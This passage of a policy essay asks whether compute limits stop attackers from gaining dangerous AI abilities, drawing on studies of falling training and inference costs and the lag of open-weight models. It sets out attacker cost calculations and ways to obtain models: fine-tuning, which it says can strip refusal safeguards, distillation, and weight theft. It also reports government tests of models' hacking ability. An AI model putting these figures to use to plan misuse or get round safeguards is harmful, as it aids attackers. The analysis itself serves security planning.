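In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed all these estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including post-training, was that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day. The table shows the main estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that uses the statistical method.

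| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Both |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 | Statistical model |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Statistical model |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | 10 times | 2 to 400 | Lines on a graph |
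| Scher at MIRI, 2025, overall view | 20 times | 2 to 200 | Lines and judgment |
| Ho at Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | Judgment |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and others are the spread between different sets of models. But they all have a lower end of about 2 and an upper end of at least 40.

Ho criticizes one of his own earlier papers for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than the paper's estimate, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases support it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better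 on a broad test of knowledge. Ho derives a rate of 2 to 5 times a year from that comparison. Reasoning training gave a further gain on some science and mathematics tests, equivalent to about 10 times as much training compute.

A tenfold fall each year is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs aren't that different. Ho suspects that most of the improvement came from better training data, some of it written by larger models whose own compute the estimates usually leave out. He also thinks some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If he is right, an attacker with little compute would gain less than the average suggests.

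Tenfold a year is the most reasonable central estimate of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen recently. Threefold is too low for a period that includes reasoning models, and 60-fold depends heavily on a few very steep trend lines. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses the whole range from 3 to 60, which fairly reflects the uncertainty.

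### The price of running a model

Early estimates of how fast the price of running a model falls varied even more. Across six tests, Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. For matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. These figures are based on prices per token, so they don't account for newer models often using many more tokens to answer the same question.

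Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by calculating the cost of running a whole test on each model, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only the models that were cheaper or better than anything released before, and fitted a trend to the price at a constant score. Prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. On the science test, the yearly factor was 31 for the best-performing group of models and only 1.7 for the weakest.

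Some of this fall comes from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, for which competition between hosting companies keeps prices close to costs. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, which they estimated at about 1.3 times a year. This left a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms, data and model design.

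An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own chips pays no provider's margin, so their costs fall only through better hardware and methods. On these figures, those costs fall by a factor of about 4 each year (3 × 1.3), somewhat more slowly than the prices companies advertise.

The newest estimate, from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), is higher. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. The price fell fastest in mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and slowest in games, by a factor of 7 to 10.

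The price in their best-known example fell much faster than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could do it for 0.04 cents. The price had fallen by a factor of about 725, or around 80 a year. At a factor of 13 a year, it would have fallen by a factor of only 47, to about 0.6 cents.

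Part of the explanation is that prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop again comes from shrinking profit margins. Someone who extrapolates from the first year will expect later declines much sooner than they happen.

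Prices can also be lower than costs. One reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for some of the decline in prices. Another reader noted that open-ended work needs retries and checking, and expected the price of a finished job to fall more slowly than the price of an answer to a test question. An attacker would also need retries and checking for a long task such as breaking into a company's network.

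The price of a fixed level of ability falls each year, but the best models are becoming more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

### How long an attacker would have to wait

Suppose a capability costs C dollars today, the attacker has a budget of B dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the capability costs C/g^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives

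t = log(C/B) / log(g).

If a capability costs $1 billion to train and an attacker has $100,000, the ratio of cost to budget, C/B, is 10,000. For training, g is the hardware rate multiplied by the yearly gain from better methods.

| Yearly gain from methods | g, including hardware | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 23 |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 3 times | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 10 times | 14.9 | 3.4 |
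| 20 times | 29.8 | 2.7 |
| 60 times | 89 | about 2 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of g, so the dispute about the fastest rates affects it less than differences at the low end of the range. Going from 3 times a year to 10 shortens the wait by almost three years, while going from 10 to 60 shortens it by less than a year and a half. At 2 times a year, the attacker would have to wait more than eight years.

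At the central rate, each further order of magnitude in the gap adds only about ten months to the wait. The same attacker could afford a ten-billion-dollar capability after 4.3 years instead of 3.4. If the attacker's budget also grows, we multiply g by the budget's yearly growth factor.

The formula also works in FLOP for an attacker whose hardware stays the same. One top gaming card could do about 10^22 FLOP of training in a year, and Grok 4 took 50,000 times as much. If better methods cut the compute needed by 3 times a year, then in about ten years a year of training on that card could match Grok 4. It would take 4.7 years if the cut were 10 times a year, and 2.6 years if it were 60 times. *The Closing Window* describes a future like this, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governments can no longer control AI by watching large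 clusters of chips. But nobody has shown that methods can keep improving at these rates for another four or five orders of magnitude, and the card's small memory would still be an obstacle.

For running costs we use the fall in price alone, without adding hardware. If an operation would take $10 million of inference today and the attacker has $10,000, C/B is 1,000. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the attacker waits 2.7 years. If it falls 4-fold a year, the rate for someone running an open-weight model on their own chips, the wait is 5 years. These waits assume a constant rate, so they are too short if the price of a capability falls more slowly the longer it has existed.

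These examples count only compute. Training a model also takes data, skilled staff and failed experiments, and those costs may not fall as quickly. The result still undermines the access claim. If an attacker with a ten-thousandth of the necessary compute has to wait only three or four years, a lack of training compute only delays them in gaining the ability.

### What happens when developers tune models to the tests

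All the estimates of falling compute and prices rely on test scores. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests without improving it as much at other work, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. A small new model may then match the score of a large old one without matching its ability, in which case the scores overstate the fall in compute needed for real ability. Newer tests add to the problem because they measure skills, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for in 2023, and older models might have learned some of these with little extra compute.

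Models with the same overall score can differ on individual tests, as the two models from the forecast do. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen 3.5 Flash both score 144 on Epoch's index. On the four individual tests that Epoch lists for both, Qwen, the smaller model, ties on one and does worse on three. In a simulated vending-machine business, for example, DeepSeek finished with $1,034 and Qwen with $463. Four tests are too few to prove that anyone tuned Qwen to the other tests, but an attacker who chose it for its overall score might find it less capable than expected.

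How much tuning lengthens the wait depends on whether it keeps increasing. If every model in the comparison were equally tuned, the yearly rate would hardly change. If tuning increased once, by enough to make new models look as if they had three times as much training compute, the attacker in the billion-dollar example would wait about five months longer than the 3.4 years in the table. If tuning increased every year and accounted for half of the apparent progress in orders of magnitude, methods would really be improving by 3.2 times a year instead of 10, and the wait would be 5.9 years. Ho thinks tuning should make us only slightly more skeptical of the fast estimates, because models that improve on tests also improve at other things to some extent, but he admits he doesn't know how to quantify this.

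## Do actors with little compute benefit equally from better methods?

Actors with little compute probably benefit less from better methods if they train their own models from scratch. Some of the most important methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a rate of progress measured on large models overstates the progress of someone who trains small ones. This is the best technical reply to the figures on falling training compute, but it is much weaker when an attacker wants to match an ability that a laboratory has already reached.

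### The experiments on old and new designs

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the methods responsible. They took a small modern model with 3.6 million weights, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Making four of them at once raised it by a factor of only 1.3, although multiplying their separate effects would predict about 3.5.

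The team then compared two whole designs. The LSTM, the leading design for language models until about 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, relates each token directly to the others. Using web text, the team trained models of each design in a range of sizes, up to about 20 million weights for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. The runs took between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with all LSTM runs below 10^17.

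In the paper's first version, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a modern Transformer that used 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one that used 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gave a total gain of more than 20,000 times from LSTMs to modern methods. A revised version puts the gain at 7.9 times for 10^15 FLOP, about 20 times for 10^16 and 3,360 times for 1.3 × 10^22, the level that a trend line through notable models gives for 2023.

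The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 in that last figure. A further factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between weights and training data, which also matters more in large runs. Everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6.

Better methods gave a builder who stayed at 10^16 FLOP about a 20-fold gain in roughly a decade. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, would have given a 32-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the rate of algorithmic progress was much closer to that of hardware progress for small builders than for large developers.

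### Two lines with different slopes

Plotting loss against compute, both on logarithmic scales, shows why the gain grows. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, which the team estimated at 1.9. Once we subtract this floor, each design's results lie close to a straight line that slopes downward. The gain from switching designs is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which shows how many times as much compute the old design needs to reach the same loss. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the distance widens as compute grows.

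The lines have the form L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the compute and A is a constant for each design. The slope α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The gain, which is the ratio of the two, therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the gain about 2.4 times larger.

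A single old invention can look like steady progress if its advantage grows with model size. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. The Transformers' advantage over LSTMs would still grow every year, and a common way of measuring progress would count that growth as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, Transformers in which only part of the network processes each token. Under their assumptions, a series of increasingly large models of this type improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

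Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to separate the gains from new methods from the gains that depend on growing scale. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept up with the largest runs, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which an attacker starting today would already be using.

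### Methods that hurt small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort methods by whether their benefit depends on scale. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally in small and large runs. A compute-dependent method does little in small runs, or makes the model worse, but helps a lot in large ones. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture of experts by 7 to 11, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they studied saved much less. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, cut compute by a factor of about 1.7.

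They also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two compute-dependent methods reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 67% and 52% of its level without them, and the larger model's to 93% and 96%. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, so in this test they helped small builders more.

This is weak evidence for a general rule because the two sizes are close together, neither compute-dependent method ever beat the baseline, and the team stopped training long before the models had finished learning. The work was even more limited at first, and a commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a summary of the research, complained that the team had tested only one compute-dependent method.

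### Methods that laboratories keep secret

An attacker can't use a method they haven't heard of, even if it works at any scale, and leading laboratories often keep the details of their training private. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every leading company regularly finds ways to save compute. Most of these methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a few by 10. An outsider who missed one tenfold saving and two twofold savings would need 40 times as much compute for the same result.

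Laboratories may also be better than outsiders at finding methods that need scale. Josephson points out that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading laboratory but far beyond most independent researchers. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much their secret methods improve efficiency in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI progress.

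Whitfill objects to the yearly estimates because of such differences between laboratories. He argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, so those with better methods may also train larger models.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides an estimate of what a small builder could gain from public methods alone. The researchers combined published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over that period, better designs cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. Measured jointly, the improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in six years, which is only slightly faster than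 the 1.49 times a year by which chips improve.

Published methods can still greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. DeepSeek described the methods behind its V3 model in a technical report. The model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better. At the H100 rental price of October 2026, 2.8 million chip-hours would cost about $7.6 million. A criminal group with $1 million a year couldn't afford that, but a small state could.

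### Objections to the experiments

The largest figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objects that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale those figures describe. According to the revised paper, if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain of 3,360 could range from 485 to about 36,000, even with the lines fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. We should therefore trust the finding that the gain grows with scale much more than we trust any estimate of its size.

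The experiments also leave out much of recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate for better data from other studies and excluded reasoning training. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data is the main source of improvement. Better data may even favor small developers. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity, so its developer must choose the training text carefully, while a large model can absorb worse text without much harm. Reasoning training probably favors large models, because a model must already solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought thinks this likely makes the method depend on scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

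Scale alone can't explain all the progress in models either. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Methods may also favor scale partly because laboratories were scaling up and looked for methods that suited them. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper on image recognition, notes that techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and that few people have much reason to make algorithms work well with little compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued instead that without growing compute, most of the innovations would never have appeared, because researchers would have wasted their time on minor adjustments and tested good ideas at scales too small to convince anyone. This dispute matters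 for predicting what would happen if everyone's compute stopped growing, but it matters less for an attacker, who can copy methods others discovered.

### Starting small and catching up

The small models in these experiments are far smaller than any an attacker would train. At the 40% rate assumed earlier, an eight-chip server does 10^18 FLOP in under three minutes, and a top gaming card takes under an hour. In a year the server does 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the compute at which the estimated gain over an LSTM reaches 3,360. Even an attacker with modest compute therefore gets most of the benefit of the Transformer.

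The criminal group with 42 chips might miss out on newer methods that help only in much larger runs. Suppose a new method improved on the Transformer's scaling slope by as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM's. The factor by which it reduced the compute needed would be about 11 times larger for a laboratory training at the scale of Grok 4 than for the group, which can do about a five-hundredth as much training in a year. This would help the laboratory stay ahead, but the group could still reach the abilities it was after.

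When an attacker is trying to catch up, by contrast, the gain from a better method depends on the ability the attacker wants, not on how much compute the attacker has. Suppose a laboratory first reaches some ability with 10^26 FLOP, and a new method with a steeper line reaches it with a thousandth as much. An attacker who knows the method then needs only 10^23 FLOP. The same method saves much less compute for an attacker who only wants a very weak model.

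However, the latecomer saves compute only through methods the laboratory didn't already use. If the laboratory used the Transformer, the earlier switch from LSTMs saves the latecomer nothing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem with a direct comparison of recent models. The comparison uses models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute than any before them, and its central result was that the compute needed fell tenfold each year. Continued gains over LSTMs can't produce this result, because each later model needed less compute than the earlier model it matched.

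Some of these falls also happened at scales an attacker could reach. In under a year, the criminal group's 42 chips could do as much computing as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. The group would still lack Alibaba's staff, its data, and any larger models that helped produce that data.

Catching up with older and weaker models has been slower. Byrnes cites nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on one eight-chip server. The training cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware and a factor of 100 to better algorithms, engineering and data. The factor of 100 works out to 1.9 times a year over seven years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026,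 or about 2.5 times a year, and credit all of it to better algorithms. Both rates are well below the tenfold rate for recent models, as we would expect if methods favored scale, but progress may also have sped up, and developers may have tuned recent models to the tests.

For the access claim, the slower rate adds years to the attacker's wait. If methods improve at the public, small-scale rate of 1.57 times a year and chips also improve, the cost of a capability falls by a factor of 2.3 a year. The attacker with $100,000 who wants a billion-dollar capability then waits almost 11 years, instead of 3.4 years at the central rate for catching up. The longer wait gives defenders much more time to prepare, but it applies only to an attacker who has to train the model.

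## Does an attacker need to train a model at all?

An attacker rarely needs to train a model, because anyone can download some of the models that large companies have trained. In 2026, the best of these open-weight models were roughly two to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. An attacker can also adapt an open-weight model, train a small model on a stronger one's answers, pay for a closed model or steal its weights. Each of these options costs far less than training a leading model from scratch.

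### Training once and running many times

A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window*. Running the model requires only enough memory to hold the weights and enough computing power to produce one answer at a time.

The largest open-weight models can run on about two dozen chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). People often compress a model's weights to about half a byte each, which lowers its quality somewhat. Kimi K3 would then take up about 1.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 19 chips, and three eight-chip servers would leave some room for the model's working memory. At the October 2026 rental price, those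 24 chips cost about $66 an hour, so an attacker with $100,000 could rent them for two months.

LeCun's figure of 2,000 hidden GPUs is far too high if he meant running a model, because 2,000 H100s could run about 80 copies of Kimi K3.

Once someone has paid to train a model, later users don't have to pay for that training again, and copying the model costs almost nothing. A one-terabyte file, about the size of a top open-weight model, fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download on a fast home connection.

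An attacker with $100,000 who had to train their own model would wait years for a capability that costs a billion dollars to train. If a developer publishes a model with that capability, the attacker can get it on the day of release, whatever their training budget.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model and counting the time between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, scored as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. A month later no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown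 to 93 days.

Epoch AI used its own index and a more lenient test, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. By that test, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 on a broader set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places its successor, GLM-5.3, on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind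 in the AI race* reports CAISI's result for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
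| The Decoder, on CAISI's tests | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has no clear trend. On AISI's hacking tests, it shrank from 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. On Epoch's general index, it grew slightly, from an average of 3 months between January 2023 and October 2025 to 4 months in early 2026.

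The true lag is probably somewhat longer than most of these figures. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker in private testing than DeepSeek's report suggested. Laboratories also don't always release their best models, so the most capable closed model may be further ahead than public comparisons show.

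Open-weight models have nevertheless become useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which drew so much attention in January 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

### A short lag can still leave out a dangerous ability

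An open-weight model can be a few months behind closed models on average but further behind on particular abilities. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when it came out, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was much worse than the best closed models at attacking software.

In one test, each model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. In a second test, the models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The best closed models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17.

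Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. This difference matters less to a defender than the averages suggest, because an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might well have noticed the nine failures.

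The measured lags also give the age of closed models that open-weight models have already matched, which may not predict how long the next match will take. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that its lag of four to seven months doesn't predict when open-weight models will reach that level. By October, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. At least some of this ability had therefore reached open-weight models within months.

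### Models that fit on one graphics card

An attacker with a single gaming card has to use a much smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated that an RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could hold a compressed model of up to about 40 billion weights. The best models of that size were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

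Scores from 2026 suggest that the lag is still within that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the small model that had matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by February 2026, has 35 billion weights in total, so a compressed copy would fit on the card. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which came out ten months earlier. The lag is therefore roughly ten months, although both scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch tested a version hosted on Alibaba's servers, and a copy compressed to fit a gaming card may do a little worse.

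Long tasks reduce the size of the model that the card can run. For its limit of 40 billion weights, Epoch assumed that the model keeps about 8,000 tokens of text in its working memory, which takes 6.6 of the card's roughly 30 gigabytes. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. By Epoch's estimate, that much text takes about 15 gigabytes, which would leave room for only about 25 billion weights. Developers can shrink the working memory. A user can also keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

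Small models may also be further behind on real work than on tests. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Qwen 3.5 Flash's weak result in the vending-machine simulation may be an example. An attacker would probably notice the gap if the model had to work unaided for hours, but might never notice it if a model running on one GPU only had to write fraudulent letters.

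### Adapting a model

People who download a model can also train it further, or fine-tune it, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the compute for a given model is proportional to the number of tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. A user who fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, uses about 1/180,000 of the original compute. Reaching 1% would take 180 billion tokens. Fine-tuning usually uses 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about half as fast as 8-bit. At 40% of peak speed, the 100-million-token job takes about 30 H100-hours, which cost around $80 at the October 2026 rental price.

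Renting the hardware is often the smallest part of the cost. Someone also has to collect good examples for the task, and the first few training runs may fail. Training a model to carry out long tasks by trial and error takes more compute than training it on finished examples, because the model has to make many attempts and each one requires inference.

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a particular task, such as writing in a certain style or using a certain program. It adds less to the model's general ability, so the attacker remains about as far behind the leading laboratories as the downloaded model was. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, such as its training to decline harmful requests. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist manipulation through prompts.

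### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on the output of a stronger one, which saves much of the compute and data the new model would otherwise need. Meta used this method for Muse Glimmer, its open-weight family from August 2026 that can run on one graphics card. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Glimmer learned from Muse Spark, Meta's larger private model. People who download Glimmer therefore benefit from Spark's training without access to Spark's weights.

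Distillation can improve a small model a lot. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen model with about 32 billion weights scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science. DeepSeek trained a model from the same family on output from R1, which is about 20 times as large, and that model scored 62%. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached that level four months earlier. The best closed model at the time, o1, scored 75%.

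A group of university researchers nearly matched this result with hardly any compute. They collected questions with step-by-step solutions from one of Google's reasoning models, selected the 1,000 most useful, and trained a Qwen model of the same size on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $19 at the October 2026 price. Their model, s1-32B, scored 59.6%. The $19 doesn't include the researchers' time, their earlier experiments or the work of selecting the examples. More importantly, it doesn't include the far larger sums that Alibaba and Google had spent on the two models the researchers started from.

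Distilled models may be weaker in practice than on tests, because they learn mainly from the kinds of answers they were shown. The blogger thezvi judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was "somewhat distilled", probably did better on tests than in practice, and was about six months behind the closed models. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at attacking software. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's training relied on other companies' models, so this remains a guess.

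Companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers from training competing models on the output. Some also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. These measures make it harder to collect millions of answers, but someone who needs only a thousand is much harder to stop. Attackers can also distill from a large open-weight model, which they can run without a company monitoring their use.

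### Paying for a closed model

An attacker who pays for a closed model can use the most capable models on the market immediately and doesn't need any chips. The price is rarely an obstacle. One 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated that the same number of tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

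Supervision is a much greater obstacle. The developer of a closed model can watch customers and cut them off, block individual requests, improve the safeguards after an incident, and withdraw the model. An attacker can try to avoid a ban by using stolen or resold accounts, but the requests still pass through the developer's servers. None of these controls is reliable, but each makes a long attack with many requests riskier than a short one.

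Because of safeguards, the measured lag of open-weight models may give defenders less protection than it seems to. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. An attacker therefore chooses between a weaker open-weight model that will attempt almost anything and a stronger closed model that may refuse. For misuse that the safeguards block well, the open-weight model may be more useful in practice.

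### Stealing the weights

Stealing a closed model's weights would give an attacker the stronger model without supervision. The thief might even get an unreleased model that is more capable than any available to customers. Theft takes hacking skill or a willing employee, but very little compute. Running the stolen model does require servers, probably with dozens of chips for a leading model.

Laboratories have to protect every copy of a model's weights, and there are many. *The Closing Window* points out that developers train leading models with many copies on different chips and save many more along the way. Each server that answers customers' requests also needs access to a copy. If someone steals the weights, the laboratory can't withdraw them, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

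The weights of one major model have already leaked to the public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, where anyone could download them. The case shows how quickly copies spread after a leak. But because Meta had been sharing the weights with many outsiders, we can't infer from it how hard it would be to break into a laboratory that shares its weights with nobody.

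For now, theft is probably realistic for capable states and insiders, but much less so for ordinary criminals. Laboratories can limit how many employees have access and how much data can leave their servers, and a terabyte transfer is easier to notice than a stolen password. Most criminals also have little reason to try, since they can download a model only a few months behind.

### If companies stop releasing weights

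The lag depends on a few companies continuing to give away models that cost them a great deal to train. They may stop, either to earn more from selling access or because a government objects to the release of a dangerous model. Meta built its reputation in AI on open Llama models, but kept Muse Spark private when it introduced the model in April 2026. In August it said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time.

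If one company stopped releasing open-weight models, it would make little difference, because attackers can use the best model that anyone else releases. If all Chinese developers stopped, the lag would grow more. On Raschka's measure, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind in December 2026, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If every developer stopped releasing model weights, the models already released would remain in circulation. Attackers could keep adapting them, and could run them more cheaply as chips improved. To get abilities that appeared later, they would have to train a model themselves, distill one, get past a closed model's safeguards or steal its weights. Training budgets would matter again for those abilities. The access claim would be much stronger than it is today, but it would still fail for any threshold harm that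 the released models already make possible.

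## How much ability does a large compute gap buy?

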